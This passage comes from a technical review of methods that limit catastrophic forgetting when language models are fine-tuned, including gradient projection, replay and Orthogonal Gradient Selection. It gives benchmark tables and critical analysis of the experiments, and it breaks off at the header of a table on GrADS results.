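| Original model | 2.1% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 73.5% |
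| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 69.3% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| LoRA | 9.1% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 71.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 52.7% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 76.0% |

Ikram and colleagues also fine-tuned without the projection and found clear damage to earlier abilities, so the evidence that projection itself helps is stronger than for SafeGrad. As few as 100 reference samples were enough to preserve general abilities. The edits were less reliable when the prompt lacked the question-and-answer format. Without that format, CrispEdit scored 28.4 percent on another set of 3,000 facts and AlphaEdit scored 73.9 percent, although AlphaEdit again did more damage to general abilities.

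### Replay with gradient alignment

Another approach tries to make gradients agree in the first place. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) combines replay with Reptile, a method that adjusts the parameters every 500 batches:

θ ← θ_old + 0.1(θ_new − θ_old)

Here θ_old is the model's parameters 500 batches earlier and θ_new is its current parameters, so the model keeps only a tenth of the change. For small learning rates, theory predicts that this favours parameters at which the gradients of different batches have positive inner products. If the batches mix old and new examples, learning new material should interfere less with the old.

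The experiments used Llama-style models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens each of English, French and German, in that order. The table shows the loss on English text for two of the four model sizes.

| Training | 560M: after English | 560M: after German | Rise | 6B: after English | 6B: after German | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.30 | 4.20 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
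| Reptile only | 3.10 | 4.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.20 |
| 25% replay | 2.90 | 3.53 | 0.63 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| 25% replay and Reptile | 2.70 | 3.38 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.16 |

Combining replay with gradient alignment gives the lowest final loss in the table, and the paper concludes that the two work well together. But much of the advantage existed before the models saw any French, so that part can't be due to less forgetting. Replay alone reduced the rise in English loss at three of the four model sizes. Adding Reptile to 25 percent replay reduced the rise only for the one-billion-parameter model, from 0.28 to 0.07. These losses also don't show whether the gradients became better aligned, since keeping only a tenth of each movement could limit forgetting by itself.

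The extra cost of Reptile is negligible, while 25 percent replay needs about a third more computation per new token.

### What projection and selection can guarantee

The gradient (−0.6, 0.8) shows the main advantage of projection. With a reference direction of (1, 0) and a learning rate of 0.01, the first-order effects of one step are:

| Treatment of the example | Change in reference loss | Change in the example's own loss |
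|---|---|---|
| Train on it unchanged | +0.006 | −0.0100 |
| Project its gradient, then train | 0 | −0.0064 |
| Drop it | 0 | 0 |

Selection offers only the first and last rows. Projection keeps a fraction 1 − cos² of the progress on the example, which is 64 percent at a cosine of −0.6 and 99 percent at −0.1. At −1 it keeps nothing, which is the same as dropping the example. When cosines are small, as they often are in large models, projection keeps nearly all of what the model would lose if the example were dropped.

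Selection can sometimes get the same result as projection by keeping an aligned example that offsets the conflicting one, but only if the data contains such an example.

Projection can also adjust to changes in the model during training. GEM and A-GEM check each gradient against reference gradients computed at the current parameters, and OGPSA refreshes its directions every few steps. Selection relies on a measurement made before training, which can go out of date, as OGPSA's directions did when they were not refreshed.

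The guarantee is still narrow. Like a selection score, it covers only the reference examples and only the slope of their loss.

As with selection, the optimizer can undo the projection, because its rescaling can turn an orthogonal gradient into a harmful step. This applies to Yu and colleagues, who pass the projected gradient to optimizers such as Adam, and to SafeGrad, which uses AdamW. Projecting the final update instead of the gradient would avoid the problem. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (2026) examines such failures and proposes a fix.

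The overhead of these checks varies widely. OGPSA increased the time for supervised fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while replay took 4 hours 5 minutes. SafeGrad used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning. CrispEdit takes about six minutes for 3,000 edits once it has its curvature tables. "Prohibitive" is therefore too strong for some recent methods. Selection still has practical advantages, because developers can reuse the scores for several training runs and leave the training code unchanged. They could even use it with a fine-tuning service that accepts data but gives no access to gradients, if scores from a proxy model carry over to the service's model.

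A more serious doubt is that selecting examples by their cosine with the average reference gradient may keep only the less important part of what makes projection work. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* found that projection methods reduce forgetting mainly by steering updates away from directions of high curvature for the old tasks. Avoiding conflict with the old tasks' gradients contributed very little. CrispEdit's results are consistent with this, since it ignores the slope of the loss and still preserves general abilities. The cosine measures only that slope, so it gives a selection method no information about curvature.

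## Orthogonal Gradient Selection: the method and its results

Orthogonal Gradient Selection (OGS) combines the gradient scores described earlier with replay of general examples, a small proxy model, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, OGS gave higher domain accuracy and better retention than every other selection method they tried. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from choosing examples with orthogonal gradients.

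### How the method works

OGS first trains a policy on the proxy model, which Zhang and colleagues call the Navigator. It then uses the policy to choose data for the larger target model. The method groups the candidate examples into clusters, so the policy only has to choose a cluster at each step. During a practice run, the proxy repeats this cycle:

1. Compute the orthogonality and conflict scores of each cluster.
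2. Combine them with measures of current performance to form the state, which is the information available to the policy.
3. Draw a cluster at random, with probabilities that the policy sets from the state.
4. Train the proxy on a batch from that cluster.
5. Record a reward and a cost for the step.

After each run, the algorithm updates the policy and resets the proxy to its original parameters. Once the policy is ready, the target model trains by ordinary supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, and each batch comes from the cluster the policy rates highest. The training data also include some general examples for replay.

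The reward is for progress on the domain, and the cost is for damage to general abilities. Zhang and colleagues train the policy with PPO-Lagrangian. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. The Lagrangian version maximises

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily damage, measured as cost, is penalized. It rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls, but never below zero, when the average cost is under the limit. Suppose one cluster brings a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, and another brings a reward of 3 and a cost of 1. The first is better when λ is below 1, and the second is better when λ is above 1. The algorithm adjusts λ until the policy roughly meets the limit, so nobody has to set λ by hand.

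The conflict score's role in choosing general examples for replay is less clear. If the method replays the examples with the highest scores, the first-order argument doesn't support that choice, because a step on such an example should raise the average general loss. Zhang and colleagues do not compare this choice with replaying random general examples, so their results show the effect of replay but not whether choosing examples by conflict score improves it.

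### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues used three domains:

- **Medicine:** about 10,000 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions.
- **Law:** a sample of 10,000 items from LegalBench, which tests tasks such as interpreting contracts.
- **Finance:** about 6,000 questions from FinQA, which requires calculations based on financial reports.

The experiments fine-tuned five target models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, three from the Qwen3 family and two from the Llama 3 family. Qwen3-0.6B was the proxy for the Qwen3 models and Llama-3.2-1B for the Llama models. The experiments tested budgets of 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent of the candidates, as well as training on all the data.

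Every run used LoRA at rank 16, AdamW, a peak learning rate of 0.0002, batches of 64 and three passes through the selected examples. At a budget of 10 percent, 1,000 examples are selected from a domain of 10,000, and training on them takes about 47 steps. Training on all 10,000 takes about 470 steps.

The paper compares OGS with random selection and four other methods. One selects by perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts an example. Another approximates influence functions by summing gradient inner products at three points in training. The third, LESS, selects examples whose gradients resemble those of a domain validation set. The fourth, GrADS, from *Learn More, Forget Less* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), selects by gradient size and ignores direction.

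The table shows results for the two eight-billion-parameter targets at a 10 percent budget. The domain average covers the three domain tests, and the general average covers GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Qwen3-8B: domain | Qwen3-8B: general | Llama-3.1-8B: domain | Llama-3.1-8B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 51.9 | 69.1 | 47.9 | 59.0 |
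| Perplexity | 53.2 | 68.5 | 49.5 | 58.8 |
| Influence functions | 54.3 | 69.0 | 50.1 | 59.5 |
| LESS | 59.0 | 64.6 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| GrADS | 59.6 | 70.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| OGS | 62.1 | 72.1 | 57.9 | 62.0 |
| All data | 66.0 | 60.3 | 61.6 | 53.1 |

On both models, OGS beat random selection by about 10 points on the domain tests and 3 on the general ones. It beat GrADS, the strongest alternative, by 2.1 to 2.5 points on the domain tests and about 1.5 on the general ones. OGS had the highest domain and general averages of any selection method in all 20 combinations of model and budget.

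Training on all the data still gave better domain performance than OGS at this budget, by about 4 points on both models. OGS matched or beat full-data training only at a 30 percent budget, although Zhang and colleagues describe its domain performance as comparable or better at the smaller budget too.

### Training on less data also reduces forgetting

Much of OGS's advantage over training on all the data comes from training less. On Qwen3-8B, OGS preserved 11.8 points more general ability than training on the full dataset. Training on a random tenth of the data preserved 8.8 points more than the full dataset, so about three-quarters of OGS's advantage does not depend on gradient scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share is about two-thirds.

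The results for Qwen3-8B at other budgets show the same effect. Each cell gives the domain average followed by the general average.

| Budget | Random | LESS | GrADS | OGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49.1 / 70.3 | 55.6 / 65.9 | 56.0 / 71.1 | 58.8 / 72.7 |
| 10% | 51.9 / 69.1 | 59.0 / 64.6 | 59.6 / 70.5 | 62.1 / 72.1 |
| 20% | 54.8 / 67.6 | 61.6 / 61.5 | 62.1 / 68.9 | 64.3 / 70.8 |
| 30% | 57.4 / 66.0 | 63.9 / 58.0 | 64.2 / 67.5 | 66.1 / 69.9 |

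For every model and method, the general average fell each time the budget rose, though it fell more slowly with OGS. Between budgets of 10 and 30 percent, Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score fell by 2.4 points with OGS, which Zhang and colleagues call "nearly flat", and by 3.3 points with random selection.

Comparing the methods at similar domain accuracy is fairer than comparing them at the same amount of data, as the 10 percent comparison does. OGS at 5 percent did slightly better on the domain tests than random selection at 30 percent and scored 6.7 points higher on general ability. At 30 percent, OGS matched the domain accuracy of training on the full dataset and kept 9.6 points more general ability. Both results strongly favour OGS.

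OGS's lead over random selection in general ability was also larger at a 30 percent budget than at 5 percent for all five models. On Qwen3-8B, it grew from 2.4 points to 3.9. We would expect this if OGS protects old abilities, because longer training does more damage for it to prevent.

#### Why LESS forgets so much

Qwen3-8B scored lower on general ability after training on the 30 percent of the data that LESS selected than after training on all of it (58.0 percent compared with 60.3), despite training for less than a third as many steps. The same happened with the other four models. Data volume therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the choice of examples also matters.

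Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the updates, arguing that the examples most similar to the target domain often conflict sharply with general knowledge. But LESS could also cause forgetting by moving the model further. It picks examples whose gradients all resemble one target, so successive steps would tend to add up, whereas steps on a varied sample partly cancel. The larger total movement would teach the domain faster and do more damage through curvature, even if it started out orthogonal to the reference direction. Measuring how far each method moved the parameters would help separate the two explanations.

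### Replay protects, and orthogonal selection teaches

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of OGS and tested the remaining method on Qwen3-8B. Two of these tests, along with random selection, show the effects of orthogonal selection and replay, both separately and combined.

| Version (10% budget) | Domain | General | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 51.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 |
| Orthogonal selection, no replay | 61.4 | 71.2 | 66.8 |
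| Replay, no orthogonal selection | 52.9 | 71.8 | 69.1 |
| Both | 62.1 | 72.1 | 68.5 |

The paper reports these results twice, with the same general averages but some different scores. The table uses the detailed version, which agrees with the main results. The summary version has lower domain averages (59.5, 52.0 and 60.2 for the last three rows) and a GSM8K score of 68.2 for replay alone.

Orthogonal selection alone raised the general average by 2.1 points, and replay alone raised it by 2.7. Using both raised it by 3.0, only 0.3 more than replay alone, so the two seem to prevent some of the same damage. On GSM8K, which Zhang and colleagues single out as the ability most easily lost, replay alone did better than the full method in the detailed results but slightly worse in the summary.

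Differences this small could easily be noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 68 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, which would show how much scores vary with the random seed. The results therefore don't show whether replay or orthogonal selection protects better, and they don't support the idea that the orthogonality filter provides most of the protection.

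None of the other selection methods used replay, so the fairest comparison with GrADS is OGS without replay. This version's general average was 0.7 points higher than GrADS's, and both scored 66.8 percent on GSM8K. The domain average for OGS without replay was 1.8 points higher than GrADS's in the detailed figures but 0.1 points lower in the summary figures.

#### Replay on its own

Other work also finds that a small amount of replay can prevent much of the forgetting. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025), including as little as 1 percent pretraining text in the fine-tuning data kept models from forgetting the pretraining set. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that text generated by the model itself works as well when the original data are unavailable, and that replay allowed fine-tuning at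 a high learning rate without significant forgetting.

The results don't include training on all the domain data with some replay, which would be an important comparison. Without replay, the full dataset gave Qwen3-8B a domain average of 66.0 percent and a general average of 60.3. OGS at 30 percent reached 66.1 and 69.9. If replay closed most of that 9.6-point gap in general ability, the main benefit of OGS would be less training compute. Replay raised the general average by only 2.7 points in the ablation, but there was less forgetting to prevent there.

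The GSM8K results may also overstate the benefit of replay, because the general data draw on training questions for GSM8K and MMLU, and replay gives the model practice on those kinds of question. ARC-Challenge is the only general test missing from the reference set, and OGS beat random selection on it by 2.8 points, about as much as on the other two. This suggests that the protection extends beyond the benchmarks in the reference set. However, ARC-Challenge is multiple-choice, like MMLU, so practice on MMLU questions could help with it. A test of coding or translation would be better evidence about abilities that the general data do not cover.

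#### The gain in domain accuracy

Orthogonal selection mainly improved domain accuracy, raising the domain average by 9.5 points without replay and by 9.2 with it. It changed general ability by at most 2.1 points.

The theory does not predict this, because the first-order argument concerns the general loss, and being orthogonal to the reference direction does not make a gradient useful for medicine or law. The idea that orthogonal examples contain more new information does not easily explain it either, for the reasons given in the section on scoring.

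Chance should not produce such a large gain, so the scores or the policy must be picking up something useful about the examples. Several explanations are possible:

- The score may be related to another property, such as answer length, difficulty or gradient length. Examples that resemble the general data least may also be the ones with the most specialist content.
- Drawing batches from different clusters may give the model a more varied sample than random selection does.
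- The policy receives a reward for domain progress, so it may simply learn which clusters teach the domain fastest. The version without replay still uses a selection policy.

The third explanation can account for only part of the gain, because a version without the learned policy also did well. Reporting the average loss, answer length and gradient length of the selected examples would be an easy way to check the first explanation.

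Average domain accuracy was 0.7 to 1.0 points higher with replay than without it. The difference may be noise, but it fits with Kotha and Liang's *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), which found that replaying general data can improve performance on the new task as well as preserve old knowledge. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that when Kotha and Liang added replay during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, it helped as much as having up to 2.06 times as much target data.

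### The learned policy

To test the value of reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues replaced the policy with a fixed rule. The rule used a constant mixing ratio of 0.8, the average the trained policy had settled on, and took the examples with the highest orthogonality scores in each cluster. This version had a domain average of 60.1 percent and a general average of 71.5 percent, compared with 62.1 and 72.1 percent for the full method.

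The fixed rule achieved about four-fifths of the full method's gain over random selection on both averages, so most of the benefit doesn't need a learned policy. This matters in practice because ranking examples is much simpler than training a policy through repeated practice runs.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as evidence that the best balance changes during training, and write that the policy learns to favour stability early and domain progress later. But besides keeping the mix constant, the fixed rule always takes the highest-scoring examples, while the full method samples them. Sampling could help by itself, because the top-ranked examples may resemble one another and because noise largely determines the ranking among nearly orthogonal gradients. Comparing the learned policy with a fixed ratio that uses the same sampling rule would isolate the effect of changing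 the mix.

### Scores from a smaller model

Calculating the target model's gradients for every candidate would take a lot of compute, so OGS relies on the proxy to rank the candidates much as the target would. Within one model family, Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.4 to 0.7 between the proxy's cosines and the target's. A correlation of 1 means that both models rank the candidates in the same order, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

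Data chosen with the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy worked almost as well as data chosen with the target's own gradients. For Qwen3-8B, using the proxy lowered the domain average from 62.6 to 62.1 percent and the general average from 72.3 to 72.1 percent. OGS also did better than the other methods on Qwen3-14B, which is about 23 times as large as the proxy.

Selecting data with small models has worked for other methods too. Xia and colleagues found that data chosen by LESS using a small model's gradients also suited larger models and models from other families. Liu and colleagues report a similar result for GrADS.

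#### Why a moderate correlation may not be enough

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a moderate correlation makes the selected set much safer than a random one. Their argument is more convincing for high cosines than for cosines near zero. If the cosines on both models follow bell curves centred on zero, with a rank correlation between 0.4 and 0.7, roughly 28 to 48 percent of the candidates in the proxy's highest tenth would also be in the target's highest tenth. For the tenth closest to zero, the overlap would be only about 11 to 14 percent, barely above the 10 percent expected by chance.

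The difference arises because a near-zero cosine on the proxy mostly rules out extreme values on the target, but does little to distinguish a target cosine of exactly zero from a moderately positive or negative one.

Yet examples selected with the proxy worked nearly as well as those selected with the target. One possible reason is that the real cosines are not centred on zero. If most were clearly negative, for example, the most orthogonal candidates would be those with the highest cosines, and the ranking would transfer better. The scores may also agree more closely for clusters than for single examples, because averaging reduces noise. Or the benefit may come from something other than orthogonality on the target model, such as the variety or difficulty of the selected examples. A high overlap between the two selections would be evidence against this last explanation, but Zhang and colleagues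 report only the correlation and the final scores.

#### Cost

Learning the selection strategy for the 10 percent budget took 1.6 hours on an A100 processor with the proxy and 24.5 hours with the eight-billion-parameter target model, about 15 times as long.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the extra compute for selection as the proxy's size divided by the target's. This gives 7.5 percent for a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with an 8-billion-parameter target, and less than 1 percent for a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy with a 70-billion-parameter target. The estimate assumes that the target trains on as many examples as the proxy scores. If the target makes three passes over a selected 10 percent of the data, it trains on only 0.3 times as many. Selection would then add 25 percent to the compute for training the 8-billion-parameter target (7.5 percent divided by 0.3) if the proxy went through the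 data once, and more with repeated practice runs.

If the proxy model scored every candidate once, selecting data with OGS and training on it would still take only about an eighth as much computation as training the target model on the full dataset for three passes.

While the target is training, the algorithm computes a new state for it before choosing each batch, which could reduce this saving. If this means recomputing the cluster scores with the target's gradients, it would bring back some of the computation that the proxy is meant to avoid. Reusing the proxy's old scores would take less computation, but they would become less accurate as the target changes.

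### How much forgetting remains

Zhang and colleagues do not report scores for the untuned models, so their tables show which method caused the least forgetting but not how much it caused. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for the base models, which allows a rough comparison. All the fine-tuned models in this table used the 10 percent budget.

| Model | GSM8K: untuned | GSM8K: random | GSM8K: OGS | MMLU: untuned | MMLU: random | MMLU: OGS |
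|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.4 | 46.5 | 48.9 | 62.6 | 49.8 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.8 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 76.9 | 70.2 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.5 | 68.2 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 72.1 | 74.8 |

If these figures are comparable, all three models lost more than 20 points on GSM8K with OGS, and the method prevented only 8 to 14 percent of the loss seen with random selection. It did better on MMLU, preventing 16 to 39 percent. According to the abstract, OGS maintains or even improves performance on general tasks such as GSM8K. That may be true relative to the other selection methods, but this comparison suggests it is far from true relative to the original Qwen models.

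The two sets of tests may have used different prompts, though. The Qwen team gave its models four worked examples before each GSM8K problem and let them reason step by step. Without these aids, an untuned model could score much lower.

The scores at different data budgets give some reason to suspect that Zhang and colleagues used a harder version of GSM8K. Qwen3-8B scored 66.5 percent after training on a random 5 percent of the data and 55.3 percent after training on all of it. If the untuned model would have scored 90 on the same test, it lost more than 23 points in the first few dozen steps but only 11 more from using twenty times as much data. This could also happen without a harder test, because a model can quickly learn to give short answers without working through the problem. That would be the kind of suppressed ability described in the first section, and a little replay of worked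 solutions might restore it.

The results look better for Llama. The Qwen report lists scores of 55.3 percent on GSM8K and 66.6 on MMLU for Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B. The newer model scored 55.2 and 64.5 after fine-tuning on data selected by OGS, and 50.5 and 62.1 after fine-tuning on randomly selected data. If it started with scores similar to its predecessor's, OGS prevented almost all of the loss on GSM8K and just over half of the loss on MMLU. Running the untuned models through the same tests would have taken little compute and shown the actual losses.

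### Baselines and inconsistent figures

The versions of LESS and GrADS in these experiments may be weaker than the originals. For LESS, Zhang and colleagues used gradients from only the last layer to save time, whereas Xia and colleagues used LoRA gradients from throughout the network. LESS was also designed to find relevant examples in a broad pool, but here every candidate already belongs to the domain, so choosing those most similar to a validation set may select many redundant examples.

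In their version of GrADS, Zhang and colleagues kept examples whose gradient length was within one standard deviation of the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, that range contains about 68 percent of the examples, so it can't by itself determine which tenth to keep. In the original, Liu and colleagues estimate how common each gradient length is and keep the share of examples with the most common lengths. The two rules can differ considerably if a few examples have very long gradients, which pull up the average but hardly affect the most common length. GrADS was already the closest competitor, so a more faithful version might have reduced OGS's lead.

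All the methods also used the same learning rate, but Joshi and colleagues found that the choice of rate strongly affects forgetting, including in Llama-3.1-8B. A lower rate might have helped some methods more than others, and it could have narrowed the gap between OGS and training on all the data, which takes ten times as many steps as training on 10 percent of it.

Some figures in the paper's text disagree with its tables:

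- The text gives a general average of 53.0 percent for orthogonal selection without replay on Qwen3-8B. Both tables give 71.2.
- The text puts the domain average of Qwen3-14B at 64.8 percent with a 10 percent budget and describes this as equal to random selection at 30 percent. The tables give 66.4 and 61.5, which is a better result for OGS.
- The text describes the fixed rule as 1.4 points worse than the full method on general ability. The tables show a difference of 0.6.
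- One table lists the extra cost as 8 percent with the proxy and 1,400 percent without it. The times in GPU-hours differ by a factor of only 15, so the two percentages can't be relative to the same baseline.

None of these discrepancies changes the ranking of the methods. The first discrepancy matters most, because a general average of 53.0 would make replay look essential, but in the tables removing replay lowers the average by less than a point.

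### Related work since

No independent group seems to have replicated OGS as of early December 2026. The closest later work is DualSFT, which Chen, Yang and Wu (2026) propose in *One Algorithm, Two Goals*. It also chooses data by gradient direction, but its reference vector represents both the new task and the old abilities:

v = v_new + λ v_prior

Here v_new is the gradient of the loss on target-task validation examples, v_prior is the gradient of a loss that measures how well the model preserves its earlier behaviour, and λ is a fixed weight on preservation. DualSFT scores each candidate by the inner product of its gradient with v, minus a correction for curvature, and selects the highest-scoring candidates.

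This rule fits the first-order theory better than the orthogonality score does, because it rewards examples both for teaching the new task and for helping the old abilities. It also makes the trade-off between the new task and the old abilities explicit. The five candidates from the section on scoring illustrate this, using a preservation gradient of (1, 0), a new-task gradient of (0, 1) and no curvature correction. If λ is 1, candidate E, with gradient (−1, 9.95), ranks first because its large benefit to the new task outweighs its harm to the old abilities. If λ is 10, candidate B, with gradient (0.6, 0.8), ranks first and E's score falls slightly below zero.

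The curvature correction uses the typical size of each parameter's recent gradients, which AdamW already tracks, as a rough substitute for the Hessian's diagonal. It lowers the scores of candidates whose gradients point the same way as the total training gradient, especially in parameters where gradients are usually large. DualSFT needs no reference set of old examples because it computes v_prior by comparing the model with its earlier predictions.

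Chen and colleagues tested DualSFT on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, trained for coding and mathematics. The version that selects only data had the best average trade-off between learning and retention among the data-selection methods compared. This result supports using gradients to balance the two goals, but the comparison didn't test whether examples orthogonal to a general reference direction are especially valuable.

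## Does gradient direction predict forgetting better than other signals?

OGS did better than the other selection methods in its own experiments, but that doesn't show direction was the reason. Other researchers have tested more directly whether gradients predict forgetting, and some have proposed signals that don't require comparing gradients. Most tests of direction examine whether it predicts which old examples a model will forget after training on given new data. But selecting data requires predicting which new examples will cause the forgetting, and there is less evidence on that.

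### A test on questions the model had mastered

In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested five models on samples from four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, MedQA, ARC-Challenge and the commonsense test CSQA. They split each benchmark's questions by whether the model answered them correctly, then trained the model on the ones it got wrong. For each question the model had answered correctly, they calculated the inner product of that question's gradient with the average gradient of the training questions.

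Yang and colleagues took the questions with negative values, on which training should raise the loss, and compared the one-third closest to zero with the one-third furthest from zero. Each cell gives the percentage of questions the model forgot, first for the group closest to zero and then for the group furthest from it.

| Model | MMLU | MedQA | ARC-Challenge | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.4 / 48.9 | 20.6 / 62.8 | 1.0 / 23.2 | 3.7 / 38.1 |
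| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 / 37.9 | 0.0 / 54.6 | 2.0 / 56.4 | 0.0 / 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9 / 36.0 | 1.2 / 46.0 | 0.0 / 5.1 | 0.0 / 13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0 / 58.6 | 0.0 / 42.2 | 6.6 / 100 | 10.1 / 100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 / 33.2 | 11.1 / 12.6 | 0.4 / 25.9 | 0.0 / 13.6 |

The most opposed third always had more forgetting than the least opposed third, usually by a wide margin. The exception is Llama-3.2-3B on MedQA, where the two groups hardly differed. That model forgot 101 MedQA questions, only 60 of them in these two groups, so the middle third seems to have lost more than either.

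The sign of the inner product predicted forgetting much less well than its magnitude did. The group sizes imply that the inner product was negative for about 96 percent of the MMLU questions Qwen2.5-3B had mastered, yet the model forgot only 13 percent of them.

#### Direction or length

An inner product depends on both the direction and the length of a gradient, so a question can fall in the most opposed third because its gradient is long. Long gradients often belong to questions the model was unsure about. Suppose two questions are alike except that the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 on the first and 0.99 on the second. The first question's gradient is 50 times as long, so at the same negative cosine its inner product is 50 times as negative. Any small disturbance is also more likely to flip the model's answer to the first question.

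Yang and colleagues do not repeat the test with cosines or compare it with a prediction from the model's initial confidence. Confidence alone might have predicted forgetting well, since models in Su and Zhang's experiments almost never forgot the facts that a rule based only on the margin classed as safe.

#### Training only on mistakes

The choice of training data also makes conflict unusually likely. The model got every training question wrong, so training on each one lowers the probability of the option the model prefers. On a question it has mastered, the preferred option is correct, so the same change would make its answer worse.

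When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on all four benchmarks together, it learned 95 percent of the new questions and forgot 92 percent of the mastered ones. Guessing among four or five options would have kept at least a fifth of the mastered answers, so the model seems to have learned to avoid its old choices. Ordinary domain data would not push so consistently against what a model already knows, so gradients might predict forgetting less well there.

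### Updating only the parameters that agree

Each parameter contributes one term to the inner product, and a negative term means that updating that parameter should raise the loss on the mastered questions. Yang and colleagues found that about half to three-quarters of the parameters usually had negative terms. Their method, Collaborative Parameter Learning (CPL), freezes those parameters and updates the rest.

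If the reference direction is (4, 3) and a new gradient is (−3, 4), the two terms of their dot product are −12 and +12. These sum to zero, so the gradients are orthogonal and A-GEM would leave the new gradient unchanged. CPL instead freezes the first parameter, where the term is negative, and steps on (0, 4). This lowers the reference loss and keeps 64 percent of the progress on the new example.

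With CPL, the models forgot none of the mastered questions and learned at least as many new ones as with ordinary fine-tuning. But Yang and colleagues measured forgetting on the same questions whose gradients they used to choose which parameters CPL would freeze. A-GEM and Orthogonal Gradient Descent, which had access to the same questions, also kept forgetting below 1 percent on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Working parameter by parameter mainly made learning faster. In 25 passes through the data, models trained with CPL learned 25 to 75 percent more new questions than those trained with A-GEM.

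Yang and colleagues also computed the freezing rule from half of the mastered questions and tested the model on the other half. The table shows the percentage of these unseen questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B forgot.

| Training | MMLU | MedQA | ARC-Challenge | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.0 | 50.4 | 10.4 | 22.8 |
| Replay | 14.4 | 20.4 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| CPL | 10.9 | 11.6 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

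CPL did better than replay and also learned more new questions, which is good evidence that gradient signs carry useful information. But the unseen questions came from the same benchmarks as the protected ones, and less similar abilities would probably get less protection. Even changing the wording of the prompts affected the results. When Yang and colleagues tested with differently worded prompts, the model forgot 98 mastered MMLU questions with CPL and 263 with ordinary fine-tuning.

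### A broader test found almost no correlation

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, reached a very different result. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-1B, an open model with public training data, on each of 85 tasks and measured how much each copy's loss rose on about 140,000 documents from its pretraining data. They then checked whether four measures of similarity between a task and a document predicted the rise.

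| Measure | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Inner product of the task's and document's gradients | 0.061 |
| Inner product of the document's gradient and the change in the model's parameters | −0.003 |
| Similarity of wording | −0.049 |
| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 0.021 |

The first correlation is close to zero, although the first-order argument implies it should be clearly negative. If Jin and Ren used the plain inner product, it also has the wrong sign.

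The second result is stronger evidence against the first-order argument. It uses the actual change in the model's weights, so neither the optimizer nor changes in the task's gradient during training can explain the failure. The most likely remaining explanation is curvature in the loss on the old documents, although errors in estimating the gradients could also contribute. The model has already fitted its pretraining text closely, and as an earlier section explained, the slope of the loss tends to be a poor predictor of forgetting on such text. Su and Zhang's failed predictions also suggest that curvature is the cause.

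Yang and colleagues tested the theory under more favorable conditions. They used plain gradient descent with very low learning rates, compared only the two extreme groups, and counted a question as forgotten when a single answer changed. Their mastered questions also included some the model had only just got right.

Jin and Ren also used gradients to choose documents for replay, but this worked no better than choosing at random. The result is weak evidence against gradient direction as a predictor of forgetting, because Jin and Ren favoured documents with high inner products. The first-order argument implies that those documents need the least protection.

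#### Fragile documents and disruptive tasks

In these experiments, Jin and Ren gave each task one number and each document another, and predicted the rise in loss by multiplying the two. This explained more than half of the variation, which suggests that much of the forgetting depended on how much a task causes in general and how easily a document is forgotten in general, rather than on the particular pairing.

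Adding two more products of this kind raised the share explained to at least 69 percent for the first generation of OLMo models. The share was more than 88 percent for the older Pythia and MPT models, where the pattern was simpler, and about 65 percent for the newer OLMo2 models, where it was more complicated.

If individual training examples behave like tasks, a selection method could rely largely on a single measure of how disruptive each example is, without any reference direction. Gradient length is an obvious candidate for that measure.

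### Selecting by gradient length

GrADS, a method from Liu and colleagues, keeps the examples with the most common gradient lengths. It measures those lengths at the model's input and output layers during one pass through all the data. This is meant to exclude examples that are too easy to teach anything or too confusing. In practice, the method tends to select examples with small gradients. The average selected example ranked between the 27th and 36th percentiles for gradient length in the three domains.

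Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-7B-Chat on Chinese questions about medicine, law and finance. The table shows the model's accuracy on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, and on a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

| Training data | C-Eval: medicine | C-Eval: law | C-Eval: finance | GSM8K: medicine | GSM8K: law | GSM8K: finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
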